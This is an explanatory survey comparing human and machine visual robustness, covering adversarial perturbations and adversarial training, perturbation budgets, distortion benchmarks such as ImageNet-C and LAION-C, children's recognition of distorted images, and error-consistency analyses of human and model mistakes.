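# Is human vision more robust than machine image classification?

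## What is being compared when people and machines are tested for robustness?

People and computer programs can both sort photographs by the kind of object in them. Their robustness is how little their category judgements change, or how little their accuracy falls, when someone alters the pictures in a specified way. Some alterations are distortions, such as noise, blur or a patch over part of the object, which are not designed to exploit any observer's weaknesses. Others are adversarial perturbations, which are found by searching for a change that makes a particular system answer wrongly. How well people resist adversarial perturbations matters to both engineers and neuroscientists. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain can resist them, a classifier with that property is possible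 and engineers can look for the mechanism. If it cannot, engineers might do better to design systems that stay safe even when their classifier makes mistakes.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a bear in which a faint pattern of pixel changes switches a neural network's answer from bear to truck. People still see a bear, and if they notice the pattern at all, they take it for irrelevant noise. The test is unequal, however, because experimenters compute such patterns from the inner workings of a network, and nobody can do the same with a human brain. The example therefore doesn't establish that human vision has some quality that machine vision lacks. A fair comparison must account for how the experimenters found the change, how large it is, and who decides that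 an answer is wrong.

### From pixels to a category

For a classifier, a digital photograph is a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 values. A deep neural network, the usual kind of classifier, passes these values through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces one score per category. A final step turns the scores z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the category with the highest probability is the network's answer. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories in its best-known version. AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made the method famous, learned them from 1.2 million examples, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recount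 in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*

To train a network's weights, a program computes a loss for each labelled image, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which shows how to nudge each weight to lower the loss. If the weights are held fixed, the gradient with respect to the image similarly shows how to nudge each pixel value to raise the loss. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* stresses that the property that makes a network trainable also makes it easy to attack.

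### Finding an adversarial perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong category, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network choose that category while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. They succeeded on every image they tried, with every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

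Random noise is far less effective than adversarial perturbations at making a network misclassify images. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

These were all white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system's parameters. Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations designed against one system can affect another, which is called transfer. Perturbations designed against one small digit-recognition network made a second, similar network misclassify 20.3% of the images, although larger random noise caused the second network no errors. Transfer occurred even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. It matters here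 because such perturbations can affect people only through transfer.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a quicker, single-step method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by a fixed amount ε in that direction. They also proposed an explanation of why this works. Suppose a unit adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the sum the same way and the total shift is εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of equal size, the typical shift is only εm√n. For 150,528 values, the tuned change therefore shifts the sum about 388 times as far.

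The argument is exact for a linear classifier, but deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart. It found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. So the sum above gives a good idea of why random noise is a poor guide to the worst case, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

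### Training against attack

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues added freshly perturbed digits to a network's training, each labeled as the digit it came from. This reduced the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

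Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form, a problem with one optimisation inside another:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and S the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. The inner part finds, for each training image, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. The study used projected gradient descent for the inner search, which takes many small steps and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves S. Networks needed considerably more capacity to solve this problem than to label clean images. Under the strongest white-box attacks in the study, the best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten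 digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

An adversarially trained network is thus robust to image changes up to a chosen size, under a chosen measure of size. The training is also based on the assumption that people would still consider the original label correct after any change within that limit.

### How small is a small change?

A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. The L-infinity measure is the biggest change to any one pixel value. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

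Converting between a per-value limit and an L2 length requires the size of the image. A limit of 4/255, or four brightness steps, on each of the 150,528 values allows an L2 length of at most (4/255) × √150,528, or about 0.0157 × 388, which is 6.1. The length reaches that maximum when every value changes by the full amount. An L2 length of 30 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 30/388, or 0.077, which is about 20 of the 255 steps. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, treated 30 as the upper edge of the small range because they estimated that people's category judgements withstand random perturbations up to that length.

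| L2 length | What it amounts to in a 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | one pixel turned from black to white |
| 6.1 | every value changed by 4 of 255 steps |
| 30 | every value changed by about 20 of 255 steps |
| about 130 | typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |
| about 388 | an all-black image turned all white |

An attacker can also concentrate the change in a small area. Turning 300 pixels from black to white, a patch about 17 pixels square, has an L2 length of 30, but a limit of 4/255 per value would rule it out. Neither measure matches what people notice. Brightening a whole picture by 20 steps also has an L2 length of 30, yet it would rarely change what people think the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues used L-infinity as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to future research. A claim about "small changes" therefore needs to state both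 a number and the measure used.

### Object recognition in the brain

In primates, including people, signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1. They then continue along the ventral stream through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons there respond selectively to particular objects despite changes in position, size and background, as Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) describe in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. Feedforward processing is a single pass of signals from the eye towards a category decision, and most of the classifiers in this field use only this kind of processing. The brain also has sideways connections within each area and feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. Processing that uses either kind of connection is called recurrent. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and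 Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, note that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one parallel non-feedforward connection.

How long a person sees an image partly determines which of these processes an experiment tests. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) write in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that people can extract a good deal of meaning from pictures shown for 50 milliseconds or less. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* dates the first effects of recurrent processing in people to about 100 milliseconds after the image appears, with further phases at around 175 and 300 milliseconds in an object-sensitive region later in the visual pathway. Experimenters can cut recurrent processing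 short by showing a strong pattern just after the image, a method called backward masking. How recurrent processing affects human robustness is a separate question.

### Why the comparison is uneven

The largest difference is the attacker's access to the system being tested. In a white-box attack on a network, the attacker can read every weight and compute exactly how the loss depends on each pixel. Nobody has the brain's parameters, so people face only transferred attacks, which are designed against other models. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 46% under white-box attack and 64% under transferred attack, so testing it only with transferred attacks would have overstated its robustness.

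Gaziv and colleagues dealt with the problem by showing each set of perturbed images to the network used to design them, a surrogate network of the same type trained from a different random start, and people. The surrogate is the fairest match for people, since the images were designed without using the parameters of either. Even this comparison probably favors people, because the surrogate, unlike them, shares its architecture and training images with the network under attack.

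Human figures are therefore lower bounds on human sensitivity. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows how far such a bound can move in monkeys. Guo and colleagues recorded from sites in the inferior temporal cortex and used each day's recordings to refine a network model of those sites, which they then used to design the next day's perturbations. At an L2 length of 1, the measured effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, probably because the model had improved. They did not have to learn a model of the artificial networks in the same study before attacking them, and they ran 100 white-box attacks from random starting points and kept the strongest.

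Eyes also receive a different picture from the one in the file. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest detail that people can detect on a screen. At the centre of gaze, the limit was 94 pixels per degree of visual angle for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. Ten degrees away from the centre, it was 2.3 times lower for black and white and nearly five times lower for colour. A perturbation that depends on finer detail than this never reaches the brain, even if it reliably fools a network. Elsayed and colleagues allowed for the eye's limits by placing an artificial retina in front of the networks they attacked. This layer blurs the edges of the image more than its centre.

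Blur does not always prevent people from seeing fine detail, though. In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, 224 pixels covered about 6 degrees of visual angle, or about 37 pixels per degree, which is coarser than the finest detail people can see at the centre of gaze. But that limit applies to high-contrast patterns, and adversarial perturbations are usually faint, so people may still miss detail that they would see in black and white.

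A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, whereas people's answers vary because they press the wrong button, lose concentration, and have noisy neurons. With nine categories to choose from, someone who responds at random on 9% of trials will make errors on 8% of all trials for reasons unrelated to the image. Gaziv and colleagues estimated this lapse rate by including trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle, and corrected each person's results accordingly. The permitted answers also affect the comparison, because a network with 1,000 labels and a person with two buttons are not doing quite the same task.

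The "correct" label usually comes from people. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. They reject the common definition, which relies on disagreement with human judgement, because under it nobody could ever fool a person. But a perturbed photograph no longer records a real scene, so it is hard to say what it shows. They therefore kept the original image's label and assumed that a small perturbation does not change it. The judgements of people with unlimited time could then be used to check those of people who saw the image for about 70 milliseconds. There is no such check for mistakes people make with unlimited time, and Elsayed and colleagues accept that experiments on those mistakes will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

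### Three meanings of "qualitatively more robust"

The strongest claim about human robustness is that people have no weaknesses to small image changes at all. To refute it, an experimenter must find perturbations within a stated size limit that reliably move people away from the category they give the clean image. The experiment also needs a control, because a perturbation may simply make the image harder to recognize. Elsayed and colleagues, for instance, also tested the same perturbations turned upside down, which preserves their size and texture but breaks their fit with the image. The claim is harder to support, because failed attacks are weak evidence when the attacker has a poor model of human vision. They become stronger evidence as the model improves. The claim can also become true by definition, if one says that any perturbation that changes people's answers has changed what the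 image shows. Gaziv and colleagues avoid this by counting errors against the label of the starting image.

The phrase may instead mean that people have such weaknesses but that theirs are far smaller than those of machines. A natural test is to compare the perturbation budgets at which people and machines make errors equally often, under attacks with comparable access. The claim would gain support if the budget for people were many times larger and remained so as attacks on people improved. A network that withstood perturbations as large as people can would refute the claim, at least for that network. The choice of machine matters because a standard network, trained only to label ordinary images, may fail this test while an adversarially trained one passes. The human figures are lower bounds on sensitivity, so better attacks on people can only narrow the measured gap.

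The claim that human vision is more robust may also mean that people make different kinds of errors from machines, regardless of how many they make. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a person and a network could each get 90% of the images right and fail on entirely different ones. Wichmann and Geirhos recommend comparing errors image by image using error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone predict. The claim would gain support if people agreed with one another much more than with machines, and lose support if a machine's errors matched a person's as closely as another person's do.

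Testing people on images altered to fool a network gives further evidence about the kind of error each makes. If a change that moves a network's answer from dog to cat also makes people more likely to choose "cat", and not just less likely to choose "dog", both are probably responding to some of the same information in the image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement depended on which images the experimenters selected and which answers they offered, and that it fell to near chance after controlling for such details.

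## Do people still recognise distorted images better than machines?

In 2017, people recognised blurred and noisy photographs far more accurately than the best networks did. By 2025, the best models had caught up with people on some very unusual distortions and were well ahead on others. Most of the improvement came from much larger training sets. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a training set drawn from a large part of the web probably includes many blurred and noisy pictures. The most informative tests therefore use out-of-distribution images, which are absent from or very rare in a system's training data.

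### When people were ahead

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people recruited online to tell apart ten breeds of dog in photographs with varying amounts of blur or random noise. They showed the most distorted version of each photograph first and moved to a milder one only after a wrong answer, so that nobody could rely on having seen a clearer version. Participants had unlimited time and could look at labelled examples while deciding. Dodge and Karam also tested three neural networks on the same sequence of images. People and networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but people did much better on distorted ones. They stayed ahead even after the networks were trained further on blurred or noisy images of dogs.

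A year later, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) moved the comparison into a laboratory and widened it to twelve kinds of image manipulation, with 82,880 human trials. They grouped ImageNet's fine-grained labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because most people don't know the names of all the dog breeds. A network's score for "dog" was the sum of the probabilities it gave to all the breeds. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200 to limit recurrent processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

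People and three standard networks did about equally well on images whose colour was removed or altered. People were slightly ahead on low-contrast images and on two manipulations of frequency content. They were further ahead on random noise, blur, rotation, images stripped of their coarse structure, and three "eidolon" distortions, which make a picture look smeared. As the images got worse, the networks also began to put too many of them in a few categories. One network, ResNet-152, classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle.

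Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks directly on distorted images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had learned, but the skill rarely carried over to others. For example, uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other. More varied training did not help either. Networks that had learned eight kinds of image still scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of their training, where chance was about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The human participants had not seen many of these exact distortions before either, so their advantage in 2018 was that they coped better with distortions they had not practised.

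The two studies reach different conclusions about whether training on a distortion is enough for machines to outperform people. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Dodge and Karam trained on 250 photographs and gave people unlimited time per image, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained on about a fifth of ImageNet's 1.3 million images and gave people a fifth of a second per image.

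### The effect of larger training sets

In a larger study from the same laboratory, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human trials. Twelve sets came from the 2018 experiments. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, the pictures combining shape and texture, and blurred images.

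The amount of training data had a bigger effect than anything else in the study. Standard networks were trained on about 1.3 million images, while the largest training sets held 14 million, 300 million and 940 million. Conventional networks trained on these larger sets did better than a small vision transformer trained on the smaller one. Vision transformers are a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. The best of them, trained on 14 million images, slightly exceeded average human accuracy across all 17 test sets. A network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, exceeded it by a large margin.

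Adversarial training did not have this effect. The more strongly a network was trained to resist attacks, the worse it handled random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%. A network that resists small, carefully chosen perturbations can therefore still fail on large, untargeted ones.

These results may understate human performance, because Geirhos and colleagues again showed each image for only 200 milliseconds and acknowledged that people might do better with more time. CLIP, one of the strongest models they tested, may also have seen some of the distortions while training on 400 million images paired with text. The researchers thought it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of the stranger distortions, but likely that it had seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than a network trained on ImageNet had.

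That doubt applies with more force to ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of robustness to distortion after its release in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. These distortions are new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet images. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web. A high score could therefore mean that a model generalises well, or just that it has seen many similarly distorted images in training. Recent models also scored so well on ImageNet-C, and so close to one another, that the test no longer separated them clearly.

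### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built their benchmark from six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, after removing by hand any picture that fitted more than one category. This produced 131,040 test images. They evaluated 58 models, and 19 people completed 11,400 trials in the laboratory. Each person worked on two distortions, so about six people saw each distortion.

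The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Best model" and "best person" are the highest scorers on each distortion, so they can change from row to row.

| Distortion | Best model | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image | 53.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
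| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the image | 58.2 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched: strips and colour channels slide sideways | 78.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | 98.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

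On the first three distortions, the best person and the best model were within five percentage points of each other, and people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three, the best model led the best person by 18 to 41 points. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of about six people favours the models, but a single model, EVA-02, also beat the average person on all six distortions.

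The models' largest leads are surprising because they came on two of the distortions that Li and colleagues chose to test known strengths of human vision. The researchers included the geometric shapes because people readily perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, something even infants do, and the checkerboard because human vision adapts to local differences in lighting.

The models' scores varied widely. A standard ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% across the benchmark, against 47.0% for the average person and 67.5% for the best model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that handle both text and images, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. Both beat the average person overall, but they did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images, and Gemini also did worse on vertical lines.

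### Were the distortions really new to the models?

Li and colleagues compared LAION-C with ImageNet-C. Besides finding web images that resembled ImageNet-C, they showed that the same models did much worse on LAION-C when both tests used 16 categories. They also measured each benchmark's distance from a web collection, using features from a CLIP model. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which means LAION-C was less similar to the web collection.

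This is good evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't prove that the distortions were absent from the training data. Photographic mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a publicly available program. Low accuracy alone is also weak evidence of novelty, since a distortion may be hard because it removes the information needed to classify the image.

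They tested that last possibility by fine-tuning a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. So the distorted images still contained plenty of information about the category that the original model had not learned to use. The gains also support the claim that vertical lines and mosaics were unfamiliar to the model.

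The two distortions that cover up the object, stickers and geometric shapes, are a more doubtful case. EVA models learn partly by predicting hidden parts of images, a method called masked image modelling, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help them with both distortions. If so, the models had already practised looking past missing regions at length, even though the exact patches were new. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger BEiT-v2 model, which also learns by this method, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, well below the average person.

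A model may also answer correctly without recognising the object. At the strongest level, shapes covered 93% of the object on average and stickers 92%. Li and colleagues think the models probably used the remaining background, such as water around a boat. Unlike the people tested, the models had trained on other ImageNet photographs, which gave them ample opportunity to learn which backgrounds go with which categories.

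### Was the test fair to people?

Viewing time is less of a problem in LAION-C than in the earlier laboratory work. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the experiments of 2018 and 2021. They then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and a reminder appeared on the screen if they were slow. This limit may have made them miss some answers, while the models had no deadline. But the procedure was the same for every distortion, and people averaged 71.0% on glitched images, so rushing can't explain why they scored about 45 points below the best model on the checkerboard.

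A larger difference between the people and the fine-tuned model is practice. People learned the icons in a warm-up session that used different distortions from the main test, because the aim was to measure how they cope with unfamiliar ones. The model, however, was trained on the test distortions. It was then 50 points more accurate than the average person on vertical lines, but nobody has measured how well people would do after long practice on those images.

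### How much experience do people need?

If machines became robust by learning from more images, people might have done the same, since by adulthood they have spent many years seeing objects in rain, fog and poor light. If human robustness depends on that much visual experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this idea in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults.

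The children played a detective or a spy in training. They saw each photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then identified the object by pointing to one of 16 icons, with no time limit. One group saw images in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white, and heard that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. Another group saw eidolon distortions, and heard that somebody had left the pictures out in the rain.

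Children aged four to six made more errors than adults overall, but much of the difference came from particular categories. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults on cars and aeroplanes. When Huber and colleagues measured each group against its own accuracy on undistorted images, noise lowered the youngest children's accuracy about as much as adults', and eidolon distortions lowered it only slightly more. The children also outperformed the networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that robustness to these distortions is largely in place by about the age of five.

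Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images people see. There is no obvious way to count, because a child may look at the same toy for minutes. Their highest estimate treated every fixation of the eyes as a new image, or two to four images per waking second. On that basis, 13- to 15-year-olds had seen about 779 million images. The model closest to them in accuracy on distorted images had processed 7.2 billion during training, counting repeats, or about nine times as many. Counting fewer images for people, such as one per second, makes the difference larger.

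One network, trained on 14 million different photographs, did match children of six or seven in both robustness and estimated amount of data. That match holds only if repeated passes over the same photographs aren't counted. The estimates also leave out whatever evolution has contributed to the visual system, and each distortion experiment included only three adults. Even so, it is hard to explain a four-year-old's performance by the amount of experience alone. Machines had reached human accuracy on these distortions by 2022, but they generally needed more images than people did.

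### Ordinary photographs from a new source

Images can also differ from the training set without being distorted. ImageNetV2 is a second set of test photographs that researchers collected by closely following the method used for the first. A classifier that had really learned the categories should do equally well on both. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared models with five people they had trained to use all 1,000 labels. Because many photographs contain more than one object, the labellers first went through 40,000 images and recorded every label that could count as correct.

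*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that human labellers were equally accurate on the original ImageNet set and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. The best models of 2020 matched the best labeller overall. But on the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original set and 10% higher on ImageNetV2. The labellers' knowledge of these categories therefore transferred better to new photographs.

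Models have since improved, and by 2022 the best ones exceeded 97% accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs with multiple correct labels, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Expert reviewers found that nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" were acceptable answers, although about 40% were obviously wrong to a person. This shows how much a small remaining gap can depend on the labels, but it does not establish whether the drop on new photographs has disappeared.

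The same problem is worse in collections of especially difficult photographs. Researchers often build them by keeping the images that some model gets wrong, which also keeps mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human checks that about 36% of the labels in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. A low score on it is poor evidence that machines lack a human ability, because a careful person would also give some of the answers marked as errors.

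### Where people still win

The clearest recent case of people outperforming machines involves damaged writing. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. For the Chinese part, they cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms in half and joined pieces of different characters together. For the English part, they split 100 eight-letter words such as "hardware" in half and overlaid the halves, one in red and the other in green.

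Ten people reading their native language got everything right. No model identified more than about 5% of the idioms exactly. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20%. The models recognised "keyboard" in more than half of the attempts and "hardware" in none, whereas people noticed no real difference in difficulty between words.

Parts of the procedure made the English task unnecessarily hard for the models. The prompts included an instruction to answer without thinking, and the more detailed prompt described the halves of each word as "diagonally fused", although they lay on top of each other in different colours. These choices may have lowered the scores, but they probably do not explain the whole difference. The instruction not to think applied only to the English words, and the models did even worse on the idioms. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results do not show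 whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also chose alterations that people could still read, and such choices can determine whether people or machines do better. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The final small reduction that made an image unrecognisable to most people lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points and the algorithms' accuracy by only 14. The experimenters took this as a sign that human vision uses features that machines lack. But when other researchers let a machine select the critical crops, a network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one.

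Recognising an object in a distorted image is also a different task from identifying the distortion. Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, asked 18 vision-language models to choose the type and strength of a distortion from four options, without seeing the original photograph. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging answered a sample of the questions. Individually they averaged 60.2%, and their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% on the mildest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest. In four of five comparisons, the version of a model that reasoned before answering did worse than the version that did not.

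## Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

The best models now classify many kinds of distorted image as accurately as people do, but that doesn't show that they recognise objects in the same way. A person might misclassify pictures in which something hides an object's outline, while an equally accurate network might misclassify those in which the object has an unusual surface. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compared people and networks image by image. They argued that two systems with the same strategy should find the same images hard. But two systems that find the same images hard don't necessarily share a strategy, because different strategies can lead to the same answers.

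### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency, the measure of how far two observers err on the same images, takes into account only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to questionnaires:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

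Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If both are 80% accurate, by chance they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In a set of 100 images, they would share 12 of their 20 mistakes, compared with four expected by chance.

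Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for two equally accurate observers, κ can be interpreted as the fraction of images on which one observer copies the other, responding independently on the rest. A κ of 0.5 is what would result from copying on half of the images.

The measure, κ, is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person is 80% accurate and a network 95%. Even if the person misclassifies every image the network does, κ can't exceed 0.35. A low value may therefore just mean that the network is better at the task. In the usual test data, people's accuracies are closer to one another than to the models', which by itself tends to raise κ for comparisons between people.

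Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person labels a cat "dog" and a network labels it "car", that counts as agreement. Misclassification agreement applies the same kind of formula only to images that both observers get wrong, and measures how often they choose the same wrong category.

### How much do people agree with machines?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found little consistency between the mistakes of people and machines. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. On line drawings, error consistency reached 0.793 between two networks of different designs.

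Later models have come closer to people. On LAION-C, the benchmark of unusual distortions, Li and colleagues found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. But a gap remains in some tests. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), in a test with two possible answers, where chance was 50%, four models agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on images that people classified unanimously.

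Rankings of individual models are much less certain than the overall gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 comparison of 52 models with people, resampling the trials many times to see how much the results varied. People still agreed with one another more than with models, but every model's range of plausible values overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single comparison spans about 0.2, which is roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

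### Comparing distortions that are equally hard for people

Different distortions are also hard to compare because their strength settings have no common scale. The third level of blur may be barely noticeable, while the third level of noise may make an image nearly impossible to recognize. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, rescaled 14 kinds of distortion from the 2021 data by how hard people found them, then compared 31 models with people.

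For each distortion at each strength, Xu and colleagues converted each person's accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then subtracted the average for undistorted images from the average for distorted ones, and divided the result by the standard deviation for undistorted images. They used a clustering method to sort the combinations of distortion and strength into four levels of difficulty: little or no distortion, mild, severe and extreme. People did no better than chance at the extreme level, so the researchers left it out of their comparison with models.

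People agreed with one another about which images were hard more than almost any model agreed with people. When images were mildly distorted, people also often chose the same wrong category, which suggests that a slightly degraded object can look like one particular other object. This happened less often as the distortions became more severe.

Xu and colleagues ranked the models by averaging two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement, and dividing the result by the corresponding value for pairs of people. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image with small filters) and vision-language models such as CLIP both made mistakes more like people's than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, the mistakes of vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally similar to people's, and those of convolutional networks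 were less similar.

This change of order may not come from the designs themselves, because the vision-language models had learned from images paired with text, while all the convolutional networks had trained only on ImageNet. Differences in accuracy probably matter too, since being either more or less accurate than people lowers the highest error consistency a model can reach. Vision transformers were often very accurate on easy images, and convolutional networks did badly on strongly blurred ones. Each comparison also included only four people per condition.

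### Which category is mistaken for which?

Mistakes can also run mainly in one direction: distorted cats may often be mistaken for dogs, for instance, but distorted dogs rarely for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for such asymmetries in the 2018 experiments, using about 83,000 human trials with 12 kinds of image manipulation.

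For each condition, the researchers tabulated how often observers gave each answer to each true category. The 16 categories form 120 pairs, and for each pair they compared the two directions of confusion. If people call 10% of cats dogs and 6% of dogs cats, the difference is 0.04. Breadth is the share of pairs with any difference, and strength is the average difference among those pairs.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
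|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise types | 0.583 | 0.025 |

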